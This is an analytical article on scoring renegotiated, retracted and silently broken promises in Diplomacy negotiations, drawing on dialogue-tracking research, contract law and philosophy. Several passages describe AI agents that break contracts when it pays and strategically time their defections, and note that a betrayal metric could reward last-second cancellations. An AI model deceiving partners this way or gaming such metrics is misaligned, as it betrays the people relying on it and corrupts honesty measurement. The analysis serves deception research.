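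The tracker reads the phase's messages in order and handles each statement about this phase's orders separately. It matches the statement to the entry it refers to, or opens a new entry, and then identifies the step from what the statement does to that entry and who wrote it. If the entry or step is unclear, or the table forbids the step, the tracker flags the message and changes nothing. Otherwise, it applies the step to the entry and records the time and the message. If the statement announces or agrees to an order, the tracker also checks each older standing entry with the same promisor and promisee. If no orders can satisfy both the statement and the older entry, it marks the older entry "replaced" if the promisee agreed and "withdrawn" otherwise.

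at the deadline, for each entry e:
    if e is proposed, or its condition failed:
        e is "lapsed"
    else if e is standing:
        e is "fulfilled" if the final orders satisfy it,
        otherwise "violated"
```

The inner loop needs no judgment about tone or intention. Let $A(p)$ be the set of orders with which a unit would keep promise $p$. A unit takes only one order per phase, so a new statement $q$ is incompatible with the old promise whenever

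$$A(p) \cap A(q) = \varnothing$$

In Spring 1901 the fleet in Brest can hold, move to the Channel, the Mid-Atlantic, Picardy or Gascony, or support another unit. The promise to go to the Mid-Atlantic permits only that move, and the promise to stay out of the Channel permits every order except moving there. If France says "Brest is going to the Channel", this ends both promises, even if France never mentions them, because neither permits that move. An offer to support London with the Brest fleet ends only the Mid-Atlantic promise.

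The same sets define narrowing. When France follows "I'll stay out of the Channel" with "I'll go to the Mid-Atlantic", the permitted set shrinks to one order. England doesn't have to agree to this, because it loses no assurance. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, call the new commitment *stronger*, because whoever satisfies it also satisfies the old one. If France later loosens "the Mid-Atlantic" to "the Mid-Atlantic or maybe Gascony", England loses some assurance, so the ledger marks the old promise as withdrawn and opens a looser one.

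A cooler tone changes nothing by this test. "I'm not sure about you any more" is compatible with every order the fleet could give, so both entries stand. The event calculus, the logic that Chesani and colleagues use, has the same default:

$$\text{holds}(f,t) \leftarrow \text{initiates}(e,f,t_0) \wedge t_0 < t \wedge \neg\,\text{clipped}(t_0,f,t)$$

Here $f$ is a state of affairs, such as "entry 1 is standing", that an event $e$ started at time $t_0$. *Clipped* means that another event ended it between $t_0$ and $t$. The state continues until a recorded event ends it. An analyst can also use the formula to look up the state of a promise at any minute, such as the minute England last changed its orders.

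The strict test will miss some polite retractions. If France writes "I'd cover the Channel if I were you", most players would read it as a retraction, although the sentence commits France to nothing. The ledger should still list the promise as active but flag the message, so that an analyst can score the case both ways and see how much the choice affects the results.

### Linking a message to an entry

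Deciding which promise a message is about is the hardest step, because people leave out details or reply with just "sure". Of the 4,466 utterances that Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated as relevant to play, 3,306 lacked details such as a unit's type, location or nationality. DAIDE avoids the problem by requiring every reply to repeat the whole message it answers.

Builders of booking assistants face a milder version of this, which they call dialogue state tracking. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory*, store what a customer wants in thirty slots, covering restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. After each exchange, their program chooses one of four operations for every slot $j$:

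$$V_t^j = \begin{cases} V_{t-1}^j & \text{carryover} \\ \text{NULL} & \text{delete} \\ \text{DONTCARE} & \text{dontcare} \\ v & \text{update} \end{cases}$$

$V_t^j$ is the value of the slot after turn $t$, and $v$ is a new value. For a promise, the slot corresponds to the unit and the value to its order. Carryover leaves the promise unchanged, update changes the order, and "do what you like with Brest" is much like a *dontcare*. The program reads only the last two exchanges and the stored state, assuming that the state summarizes everything earlier. A tracker that worked this way could connect a retraction in minute 8 with a promise from minute 1.

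*Delete* is less suitable for promises. It resets a slot to the value it had before anyone mentioned it, so a withdrawn promise would look like one that France never made. Keeping closed entries also helps the tracker link later messages to earlier proposals. Suppose England suggests in minute 2 that Brest go to Gascony, and France declines. In minute 5 France writes "Actually, let's do the other thing". The message names no unit or place, but the tracker can copy the order from the lapsed Gascony entry into a new proposal for England to accept.

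Booking assistants fill such gaps similarly. *Amendable Generation for Dialogue State Tracking (2021)* gives the example of a customer who asks for a taxi "from the restaurant to the hotel", and the program takes both names from its stored state. When a value is missing, the tracker in *A Fast and Robust BERT-based Dialogue State Tracker for Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset (2020)* searches the earlier conversation and uses the most recent value it finds. If England had suggested both Gascony and Picardy, the most recent suggestion would be a reasonable guess, but the promise tracker should mark it as a guess.

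To interpret a customer's "sure", *A Multi-Task BERT Model for Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking (2022)* uses an operation that copies the value from the assistant's preceding utterance. This is safe when customer and assistant take turns, but in a Diplomacy chat, England's "sure" can arrive just after a new proposal from France that England has not read yet. The tracker should therefore link the "sure" to the last proposal England could have seen, and flag it if another proposal arrived within a few seconds of the reply. If players send messages in simultaneous rounds, the rule is exact, because a "sure" in round 2 can only answer something from round 1.

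### When the two powers keep different records

The analyst sees every message, while France and England each see events in their own order. Chopra and Singh show how this can lead two honest parties to disagree about whether an offer still stands. A bookseller offers a book for $12, hears nothing and repeats the offer while the customer's rejection is on its way. The seller sees the rejection last and concludes that the offer no longer stands, while the customer sees the repeated offer last and concludes that it does.

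To keep the debtor's and creditor's records consistent, Chopra and Singh give a repeated offer no effect if the offer has existed before, so a rejection cancels both copies. A seller who wants to try again must improve the terms or mark the offer as new. With this rule and four others, they prove that the records agree once all messages have arrived and the parties have passed on any news that affects their commitments. They count the records as agreeing if the debtor recognizes every commitment the creditor is relying on. A commitment that only the debtor recognizes does no harm, because nobody relies on it.

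England might release France from its promise by writing "do what you like with Brest" just as France restates it by writing "still going to the Mid-Atlantic". Under Chopra and Singh's rule, the release holds. The ledger gets the same result if it counts a message as a reinstatement only when its author had already received the release. The earlier example, in which France's retraction crossed with England's confirmation, needs no special rule because England is the promisee and cannot restate France's promise. England's message reaffirms only its own promise about London.

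Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer either side when a customer pays while the seller is cancelling, so the two parties have to agree beforehand which act takes priority. Diplomacy players make no such agreement. Suppose France promises England the Mid-Atlantic if England first warns Germany off Belgium, and England gives the warning just as France withdraws the promise. The ledger can only record that the two acts crossed, and the rule for the deadline then applies.

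Their proof also depends on every message having arrived. In ending C, England may not have read France's warning when the phase closes, and the two powers' records would then differ when their orders become final. No update rule can fix this, which is one reason to record when each entry last changed.

### Endings A and B, entry by entry

After minute 1, the ledger for the constructed example has three standing entries. Entries 1 and 2 are France's promises to go to the Mid-Atlantic and to stay out of the Channel. Entry 3 is England's promise to send London to the North Sea, on condition that France stays out of the Channel. In minute 6, France tells Germany that Brest is going to the Channel. If Germany can take this as a promise, it becomes entry 4. It conflicts with entries 1 and 2 but does not change them, because England has not heard about it.

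In ending A, suppose France writes in minute 7, "New plan: Brest to the Channel instead?" This message opens entry 5 as a proposal, and entries 1 and 2 still stand. When England answers "sure", it accepts entry 5, which replaces entries 1 and 2. If France had only asked for permission ("Would you mind if I took the Channel?"), England's answer would have been a release, and France could still have gone to the Mid-Atlantic without breaking its word.

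In ending B, France announces in minute 8 that it will move to the Channel, without asking England. The announcement conflicts with entries 1 and 2, and England has not agreed to it, so both entries become withdrawn. No new entry is added to the ledger, because a warning gives England no assurance that France could later break.

| Entry | After minute 6 | Ending A, after the deadline | Ending B, after the deadline |
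|---|---|---|---|
| 1. France to England: Brest to the Mid-Atlantic | Standing | Replaced, minute 7 | Withdrawn, minute 8 |
| 2. France to England: Brest not to the Channel | Standing | Replaced, minute 7 | Withdrawn, minute 8 |
| 3. England to France: London to the North Sea, if France stays out of the Channel | Standing | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| 4. France to Germany: Brest to the Channel | Standing | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
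| 5. France to England: Brest to the Channel | No entry | Fulfilled | No entry |

France orders the move to the Channel in both endings, so the condition fails and entry 3 lapses. England is then free to choose whether to move London to the North Sea. The entry still lapses if England reads the warning in ending B and orders London to the Channel.

The result in ending A depends on one word from England. If England had answered "hmm, let me think" and then run out of time, entry 5 would have lapsed as an unanswered proposal. Entries 1 and 2 would still have been in force at the deadline, and France's move to the Channel would have violated both.

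## Which statement binds at the deadline

When the phase closes in ending B of the constructed example, the ledger lists France's two promises to England as withdrawn. Whether France broke its word still depends on whether a promisor may end a promise just by announcing it. To score the case, an analyst has to choose the binding statement, which is the one to compare with the final orders. There are at least six rules for choosing it, and depending on the rule, the number of broken promises across the same four endings can range from zero to four.

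### Six rules and their scores

- **Every statement binds.** France must keep everything it promised England during the phase.
- **The first accepted deal binds.** Later changes don't count, even if both powers want them.
- **The last accepted version binds.** A change counts only if the promisee agrees to it or releases the promisor.
- **The last statement with usable notice binds.** A change counts if the promisee agrees to it, or hears of it early enough to change its own orders.
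- **The last statement to the promisee binds.** A change counts as soon as the promisor sends it, up to the deadline.
- **The highest-confidence statement binds.** The analyst uses whichever promise a judge is surest about, as Duffy and colleagues do.

The table scores France's promise to England under each rule.

| Binding statement | A: England agrees | B: two minutes' warning | C: five seconds' warning | D: no warning | Broken |
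|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 4 |
| First accepted deal | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 4 |
| Last accepted version | Not broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 3 |
| Last statement with usable notice | Not broken | Not broken | Broken | Broken | 2 |
| Last statement to the promisee | Not broken | Not broken | Not broken | Broken | 1 |
| Highest-confidence statement | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | 0 to 4 |

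The highest-confidence rule can give either result in any of the endings, depending on how firmly France words each message.

The other rules are easy to compare. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the shares of all promises that end like A, B, C and D. The betrayal rates are then:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{every}} &= a+b+c+d\\
R_{\text{accepted}} &= b+c+d\\
R_{\text{notice}} &= c+d\\
R_{\text{last}} &= d
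\end{aligned}
$$

If each ending happens once and nothing else does, the rates are 100, 75, 50 and 25 percent for identical play.

A different rule can also change which player looks more honest. Suppose Austria and Turkey make 100 promises each. Austria renegotiates 10, withdraws 20 with plenty of warning and silently breaks 5. Turkey silently breaks 15. Both keep the rest. Under the last-accepted rule, the betrayal rate is 25 percent for Austria and 15 percent for Turkey. Under the notice rule, Austria's rate drops to 5 percent and Turkey's stays the same. A betrayal rate means little unless the researchers state their rule. It is even more useful to publish how many promises the players renegotiated, withdrew and silently broke, because readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer.

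### Binding players to their earlier words

The every-statement rule is the easiest to automate. A program can check each promise against the orders without working out what a later "sure" refers to, and no player can cancel a promise with a later message. The formula of Wongkamjan and colleagues amounts to this rule, applied to every move their parser extracts.

The problem is that even an honest renegotiation produces a broken promise. In ending A, France promised England that it would send the Brest fleet to the Mid-Atlantic and then, with England's approval, to the Channel instead. The fleet can't go to both, so the analyst will find a broken promise whatever France orders. A player who discusses plans at length will therefore have more broken promises than one who says little.

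Counting only the first accepted deal avoids that trap, since France can always keep one promise. But if the players later change the deal, that promise is the wrong one to judge France by. Suppose England agrees to the change in ending A because it wants a French fleet in the Channel for an attack on Belgium. If France goes to the Mid-Atlantic as first agreed, it has let England down but kept its word under the first-deal rule. The rule makes sense only in a game where nobody can change a deal.

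### The last statement and the last-second message

Wongkamjan and colleagues count a silent change of plan as deception because it leaves the other player with a false belief. That reasoning supports the last-statement rule, at least when the promisee reads the message. Once France has announced the move to the Channel, England has no false belief about where the fleet in Brest is going. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, since the analyst mostly needs the promisor's messages.

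This rule fails in ending C. France can let England rely on a promise for nearly ten minutes, cancel it five seconds before the deadline, and have no betrayal recorded. A program that sent "all deals are off" to every power at the last moment of every phase would have a betrayal rate of zero. Training a model to lower its betrayal rate under this rule would therefore reward last-moment cancellations.

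When models negotiate in rounds and write their orders afterwards, endings B and C are the same, so the loophole disappears. The last-statement and notice rules then give the same scores, and the simpler one is enough.

Read literally, the rule also gives the wrong result when the promisee releases the promisor. If England writes "do what you like with Brest", France's own last statement is still its promise to go to the Mid-Atlantic, so under the rule any other order for Brest would break that promise. The analyst has to count releases by the promisee as well as statements by the promisor.

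### Consent or warning

Under the last-accepted rule, France cannot cancel a promise to England by sending a late message, because England has to agree. This fits the ordinary idea that a promise belongs partly to the person who receives it. If France could cancel whenever it liked, the promise would give England little more than a forecast of French plans.

But the rule gives England a veto. Suppose that in minute 3 Germany forwards France a message in which England promises to move its London fleet to the Channel. France immediately tells England that it knows, and that it will move its Brest fleet to the Channel to block England. England refuses to change the deal. France has been open, has given more than six minutes' warning and is only defending itself, but it still breaks its promise under this rule. France could have avoided this by making its promise conditional on England staying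 out of the Channel, but players in a ten-minute phase don't draft their promises that carefully.

If England doesn't answer, the effect is the same as a refusal. A human player with about ten messages to read per turn and a separate conversation with each other power may miss the request. In a game with three rounds of simultaneous messages, nobody can accept a change that a player first proposes in round 3. A measured difference between two models could therefore come from how attentive their partners were, or from the round in which each model proposed its changes.

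The notice rule avoids the veto and the last-second escape, but the analyst has to decide how much warning is enough. Call the minimum $\tau$, and let England's consent excuse a change at any time. The number of broken promises in the four endings then depends on $\tau$:

| Minimum warning | Broken promises | Same result as |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 seconds | 1 (D) | Last statement |
| More than 5 seconds, up to 2 minutes | 2 (C and D) | Neither |
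| More than 2 minutes | 3 (B, C and D) | Last accepted version |

The last-statement and last-accepted rules are the two extremes of the notice rule. Researchers who can't agree on a minimum notice period could report the rate for several values. If the rate barely changes, the choice of minimum doesn't matter for their data.

The minimum notice a player needs depends on the position. England could answer the move to the Channel with one order of its own, so two minutes were enough if it saw the message. If it had needed German support, it would also have needed time to persuade Germany.

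The choice between consent and notice depends on one's view of what a promise is for. If a promise creates a duty to England, only England can cancel it, but early warning removes most of the harm if the promise matters mainly because England can plan around it. For ten-minute chats the notice rule seems better, because studies of deception are mainly about players who act on false beliefs. The last-accepted rule is better for measuring how far a partner can rely on a deal once made.

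### Deals that software enforces

Some Diplomacy software settles before play starts which statement will bind. Deals were unbreakable in a 2017 league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). The league ran on BANDANA, a Java framework for programs that negotiate with each other. Contestants wrote only the negotiating part of a program, and a shared tactical module, D-Brane, chose the orders for every entrant.

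D-Brane enforces a first-accepted rule, under which a player can't make a deal that conflicts with one it has already accepted. In an example from Tan, once France has accepted a deal that sends its unit in Belgium to Holland, it can't promise to move that unit to Picardy. Under DAIDE, the later of two conflicting agreements takes precedence instead.

A single BANDANA deal can contain orders for several powers, along with provinces they all agree to leave empty. France and England could put their whole bargain into one deal: Brest to the Mid-Atlantic, London to the North Sea, and nobody in the Channel. England would not need to make its own move conditional, because the software would carry out both moves. None of the four endings could then happen, not even ending A, where both players want the change.

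Nobody can undo a deal, so an agent that accepts one too early cannot take a better offer for the same unit later. Tan's entrant, Agent Madoff, sometimes takes this risk for a move that is no better than the one it already planned. When the target province is empty, it accepts such a move with probability 0.2 and a better move with probability 0.8.

Betrayal rates in this league would be zero whatever the programs were like, so its results can show how well the programs bargain but not whether they would keep a deal they were free to break.

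### Contracts that agents can break

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) removed the enforcement to see how programs would behave. They took agents trained to play Diplomacy without talking and gave them two simple ways to make contracts. A contract covers only the coming turn and has the form $D=(R_i,R_j)$, where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the sets of actions that players $i$ and $j$ may take under the deal. An action is a full set of orders for one power.

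In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two agents can make is a peace, which takes effect if both propose it. Under the peace, neither agent may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help another unit do so.

The Propose-Choose protocol has two stages. Each agent first offers every other agent one contract, which names exact orders for all the units on both sides. Each agent then picks a single contract from those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal if they pick the same one. (They can also indicate that either of their two proposals would do, and if they rank them differently, the program chooses at random.)

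The type of contract affects what counts as a betrayal. In the constructed example, France's move to the Channel would not violate a peace contract with England, because the Channel is empty and not a supply center. The same move would violate a Propose-Choose contract that sent Brest to the Mid-Atlantic.

Neither protocol has a stage for changing a contract after the agents agree. The first accepted version is also the last, so the rules about acceptance give identical scores. The every-statement rule would not make sense if it covered proposals, because an agent can offer six different sets of orders to six other powers but carry out only one.

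The agents that always keep their contracts are called Baseline Negotiators. They do so by removing every forbidden action from their usual choices and rescaling the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi_i^{R_i}(s,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a'\in R_i}\pi_i(s,a')} & a\in R_i\\[2mm] 0 & a\notin R_i\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_i(s,a)$ is the probability that agent $i$ would choose action $a$ in position $s$ without a contract. The agents simulate the next turn under different contracts and look for one that benefits both sides. Compared with agents that could not communicate, Baseline Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal, over 10,000 games for each mix of players.

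Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that can break the contracts they make. A Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had never agreed to anything. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, simulates several possible replies and picks the most profitable one, even if the contract forbids it. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators they played against.

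Two kinds of agent fight back. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further contracts with anyone who has broken one. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to hurt the offender for the rest of the game, choosing actions that maximize

$$V_i(s')-\alpha V_j(s')$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the estimated winning chances of the agent and the offender in the resulting position $s'$. Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so reducing the offender's chances counts as much as improving one's own. Refusing to deal shrank the Deviators' advantage and in some mixes of players reversed it. Sanctions worked better: whenever Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, they won much more often than the Deviators did.

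A last type, the Learned Deviator, keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. It then behaves like a Conditional Deviator. Kramár and colleagues tuned the two thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents:

| Result for the Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
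| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a break that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Sanctions make deception rare here, but the high share of kept contracts is a weak guide to how trustworthy an agent is. A Propose-Choose agent can have only one contract per turn, so breaking one in a game of 110 turns leaves more than 99 percent intact. The Learned Deviator picks the turn when breaking a contract matters most. Sanctions also disadvantage the agents that impose them, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is not fully stable, because its members could gain by breaking contracts or by no longer punishing others.

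Every broken contract in these experiments is a silent defection, because the agents have no message for retracting a contract. The results therefore show how sanctions affect silent defection, but not how they affect renegotiation. If agents could revise their contracts, a Sanctioning Agent would need its own rule for deciding which statement binds. Under the first-accepted rule, it would spend the rest of the game attacking a partner who had done what the two of them later agreed. Under the last-statement rule, a Deviator could cancel each contract just before the deadline, gain as much as before and never face sanctions.

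Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that trust and reputation systems might help keep cooperation from eroding. These systems would face the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which changes should damage a player's reputation.

### What contract law does with changed promises

Courts have long had to decide what happens when people change their agreements. In the United States, much of the law on sales of goods comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted with small variations. It readily allows changes that both parties agree to but strictly limits those that one party makes alone.

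The New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* gives that state's version of section 2-209. It lets two parties modify a contract without "consideration", meaning neither has to offer anything new in return. Ending A would satisfy this rule, even though England gets nothing for letting France into the Channel.

The parties may also agree to a novation, which the Louisiana State Legislature's *Extinguishment of existing obligation* defines as substituting a new obligation that ends the existing one. When the parties stay the same, California law requires an intent to extinguish the old obligation, as set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1531*. France's "New plan: Brest to the Channel instead?" shows such an intent, while an offer of extra help elsewhere would not. Whoever claims a novation must prove it, according to a California opinion in the online collection SCOCAL.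 An analyst who followed that principle would treat the old promise as still in force whenever England's "sure" was ambiguous.

The result is different in ending B, because a party that announces in advance that it won't perform has repudiated the contract. Under section 2-610, in Public.Law's *Anticipatory Repudiation*, if this substantially reduces the contract's value to the other party, that party may seek remedies for breach at once and stop performing its own side. England could send its London fleet to the Channel without breaching the contract, but France would still be in breach. Contract law gives much the same scores as the last-accepted rule, with three broken promises out of four.

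Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Retraction of anticipatory repudiation* (section 2-611), a party can take back a repudiation until its next performance is due, unless the other party has cancelled, materially changed its position or otherwise shown that it considers the repudiation final. The Code calls this a retraction, but in the ledger it would be a reinstatement, because the party is taking back a refusal. According to the official comment accompanying PocketLaw's *Retraction of anticipatory repudiation*, the right to reinstate depends entirely on what the other side has done in the meantime.

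Suppose that in ending B, France writes in minute 9 that it will go to the Mid-Atlantic after all. If England has only entered a new order for London, it can still change the order back. If England has already told Germany about the French plan and promised to join an attack on Brest, it can't undo that. The ledger could use this test, so that France can reinstate its promise only if England has not yet done something irreversible because of the withdrawal.

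Section 2-209 has a similar rule for a party that has waived part of what the other owes it. That party can demand full performance again if the other receives reasonable notification, unless the change would be unjust because the other has relied on the waiver. England could therefore release France in minute 4 and change its mind in minute 5, provided France had not yet relied on the release in a way it couldn't reverse. The ledger has no step for this because only France can reinstate its promise. Since the rule requires the other party to receive the notification, it also supports measuring notice from the promisee's side.

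The parties may write their own rule for changes. Under Section 2-209, a signed agreement can require that any change to it be made in another signed document. France and England could similarly agree that no change counts after minute 8, and an analyst who found such an agreement in the messages would have good reason to use it instead of a general rule.

The comparison with contract law fails on enforcement, because no promise in Diplomacy is enforceable. A court can order a seller who breaches a contract to compensate the buyer, without finding that the seller lied. England has no such remedy, and it loses the Channel whether or not France was entitled to change its mind. England can protect itself only by changing its orders before the deadline or by retaliating in later turns. Early warning is therefore more useful to England than to a buyer who can sue, which is a reason to give France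 more credit for ending B than it would get under contract law.

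## Telling renegotiation, retraction and silent defection apart

When a power's final orders depart from a promise, three questions settle how the promise ended:

1. Did the promisor tell the promisee before the deadline that the promise no longer stood?
2. Did the promisee agree to the change?
3. If it didn't agree, could it still change its own orders?

If the promisor said nothing, the departure is a silent defection and the other two questions fall away. Otherwise the second question separates renegotiation from explicit retraction (agreement counts however late it comes), and the third separates a useful warning from a useless one. For the constructed example the answers are:

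| Ending | Told? | Agreed? | Could still act? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Renegotiation |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Explicit retraction with usable notice |
| C | Yes | No | No | Explicit retraction without usable notice |
| D | No | No | No | Silent defection |

The questions apply only while the promise stands, so France owes England no message after a release.

Only a message from France counts for the first question. If Germany leaks the plan in minute 7, England can protect itself at least as well as in ending B, but France has still defected silently. An analyst who asked only whether England knew would credit France for Germany's leak.

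The answers also don't show whether France meant the promise when it made it. A player can lie in minute 1 and openly retract the promise in minute 8, or promise sincerely and later drop it without saying so.

### Measuring notice

In continuous chat, notice is the number of seconds left once the promisee could have read the retraction:

$$\text{notice} = T - t_{\text{readable}}$$

$T$ is the moment the phase closed, and $t_{\text{readable}}$ is normally when the server stored the message. A reply sets a minimum for how long the recipient knew of the message before the phase closed. Without a reply, that minimum is zero. Suppose the server stores France's retraction at 8:05, England answers "then I am covering the Channel" at 9:10, and the phase closes at 10:00. The notice is 115 seconds, and England knew of the retraction for at least the last 50.

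When models write in simultaneous rounds, seconds mean nothing. What matters is whether the promisee has another message to send or only its orders. With three rounds the possibilities are:

| France retracts in | Messages England can still send | What England can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Two | Arrange help from Germany and change its orders |
| Round 2 | One | Ask Germany for help, without seeing an answer, and change its orders |
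| Round 3 | None | Change its orders |

A round-3 retraction is therefore enough in the constructed example, but it would come too late if England needed German support.

Even the bottom row applies only if whatever writes England's orders has seen the retraction. In the harness of Duffy and colleagues, the model bases its orders on its own summary of the talks. A round-1 retraction has several chances to reach that summary, since England can object to it in round 2 and France can repeat it in round 3, but a round-3 retraction has only one. If a harness collected the summaries before it delivered the last messages, every round-3 retraction would be useless, however plainly worded.

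Such a case needs two entries in the results. France acted as it did in ending B, warning England while England's orders were still open, so scoring the case only as a betrayal would blame France for a software fault. But England acted on a false belief, as in ending D, and scoring the case only as a fair warning would hide England's loss.

### Annulling, retracting and amending

Philosophers of language call a promise a speech act, meaning something a person does by speaking. Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, distinguishes three ways of undoing a speech act. *Annulling* it means finding that it never took effect, as when a couple learns that the priest who married them was a fake. *Retracting* it means ending the effects it did have. *Amending* it means keeping it but changing its content or strength, as when a speaker turns a request into a plea.

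Suppose France promises that its army in Paris will support London into the Channel. An army can't support a move into the sea, so no order would keep this promise. It is better to mark the promise as void than to count it as a betrayal, and to note separately that France may have known the rules and offered worthless help on purpose.

Amendment is easy to miss because the order stays the same. "Brest is going to the Mid-Atlantic" may become "Brest is probably going to the Mid-Atlantic". France has turned a promise into a forecast, and England has lost the assurance it had, so the ledger should treat the message as a withdrawal. ("I'll *try* to go to the Mid-Atlantic" is different. Every move in Diplomacy is an attempt that another unit may block, so a player who says "try" has promised the whole order.)

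A retraction ends a commitment from the moment it takes effect, but the commitment still existed until then. Caponetto calls this retrospective but not retroactive. A retraction also doesn't undo what the promise caused. By minute 8, England may have ordered London to the North Sea and turned down a German offer because it trusted France, and France's message reverses neither. The promisee has to deal with these effects, which is a further reason to measure notice.

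On the same account, people can retract only their own speech acts, so England's release of France from a promise is not a retraction, because France made the promise.

Accounts differ on whether a retraction needs the other side's acceptance. Caponetto thinks it depends on the act. A boss can take back an order at will, but someone who takes back a promise arguably has to give reasons, and some retractions fail unless the audience accepts them. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats every retraction as a proposal that others can reject. In its example, Shannon bets sixpence that it will rain, Raymond takes the bet, and Shannon looks at the forecast and tries to back out. Raymond answers, "Too late." France is in much the same position if it retracts its promise after noticing how weakly England has defended the Channel. If England replies "no, you gave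 your word", France's message still counts as an explicit retraction under the three questions, but on this account it does not end the promise.

### Hard cases

Suppose France has promised to move to the Mid-Atlantic, then writes in minute 8, "I may need to rethink the west." England might guess that France will break the promise, but the sentence doesn't rule out any order, so the promise stands and a move to the Channel is a silent defection. If hints counted as retractions, a player could put one vague sentence into every conversation and none of their defections would count as silent. "I can't promise the Mid-Atlantic any more" is a retraction because it ends the promise, even though it names no new order.

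A player can also bury a clear retraction in a long message. Suppose France sends England 300 words about the Balkans with "Brest goes to the Channel" in the middle. France has told England, so the answer to the first question is yes. The length affects the third question, because at 240 words a minute England needs 75 seconds to read it all. If only a minute remains, England may never reach the retraction. If the message also opens with "our deal is fine", England has two incompatible statements and no way to choose between them. It seems fairest to let the promise stand, since France caused the confusion and could have cleared it up with one more line.

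An analyst should judge a retraction separately from the excuse given for it. Suppose France announces the move to the Channel and blames an English plot that it has invented. England now has the true belief about the Brest fleet that it needs to defend itself, so the retraction counts, and the excuse is a separate lie. Caponetto notes that insincere reasons may make a retraction defective. False reasons matter more when France asks for consent. If England agrees to the change only because France falsely claims that Germany is about to invade, France has obtained the agreement by deception, and an analyst should downgrade the renegotiation to a retraction. An excuse that arrives after the deadline does not change the classification. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the example of a player who claims to have typed the order wrong, which may be a second lie to cover the broken commitment.

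In another case, England asks in minute 7, "Still going to the Mid-Atlantic?", and France doesn't answer. England may become suspicious and cover the Channel anyway, but France hasn't told England anything, so France's move is a silent defection. It is harder to say whether the silence was deliberate, because France may have been busy in another conversation or the question may have come in the last round.

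England can't rely on sensing the danger itself. In the games Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, recipients marked 162 of the 2,276 messages between human players as lies. Senders marked 45 as lies, and both marked the same message in only five cases.

If France retracts a promise in minute 8 and then reassures England in minute 9, whether the promise is back in force depends on what the reassurance says. "Forget that, Brest is going to the Mid-Atlantic" reinstates it, so a move to the Channel is again a silent defection. If France says only "Don't worry, we're still friends", the retraction stands because France hasn't committed to any order, but the analyst should flag the case because the friendly tone may well have kept England from acting on the retraction.

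The last difficult case is a broken promise that helps the promisee. Suppose France promises England to move its fleet from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic, but leaves it in Brest without telling England. England is probably better off, because from the Mid-Atlantic the fleet could have reached the Irish Sea next turn and threatened Liverpool. Under the three questions this still counts as a silent defection, which makes some sense because England may have planned around a French fleet at sea. But a researcher who wants to measure harm should record who gained from each broken promise as well as whether the promisor announced the change.

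### Why an announced breach may still be a breach

The answers to the three questions describe what happened but don't settle whether it was wrong for France to end B. Philosophers disagree about that because they disagree about what makes a promise binding.

One group holds that a promise gives the promisee control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes H. L. A. Hart's remark that the promisee gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in the matter. David Owens goes further, arguing that people want such authority for its own sake, apart from any interest in knowing what others will do. On this view, France's warning gives England information, but France owed England a say in the decision, so Ending B is a breach and would have been one even with two hours of notice.

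A second group holds that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations the promise creates. T. M. Scanlon is its best-known member. Under his Principle F, a person who deliberately assures another that they will do something, knowing that the other wants that assurance, must do it unless the other consents to its not being done. The principle allows an exception for "special justification", which might cover France breaking a promise if England were about to attack it. It has no exception for a promisor who gives a warning, even one that corrects the expectation in time.

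Scanlon does accept warnings where nobody has promised anything. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), his other principles let someone who has raised a false expectation correct it instead of living up to it. The notes illustrate what a promise adds with the story of a guilty secret, in which a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He wants the assurance itself. He would have done nothing differently without your promise, so he has made no plans that a warning could save.

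For Diplomacy, this suggests a distinction between a promise and a stated plan. If France says "I'm thinking of the Mid-Atlantic", it raises an expectation that it may correct with a timely message, but at least on Scanlon's view, such a message would not release it from "I promise you the Mid-Atlantic". Judges that count both suggestions and firm commitments as promises miss this distinction.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's account is more lenient toward France. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a promise invites the other person to plan around it, and that breaking it wrongs that person only if some loss follows. England can still cover the Channel in ending B but not in ending C, so early warning may remove the wrong entirely in B. This account fits the notice rule better than the other philosophical accounts do, but it has the awkward implication that France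 does not wrong England by defecting silently if England happens to lose nothing by it.

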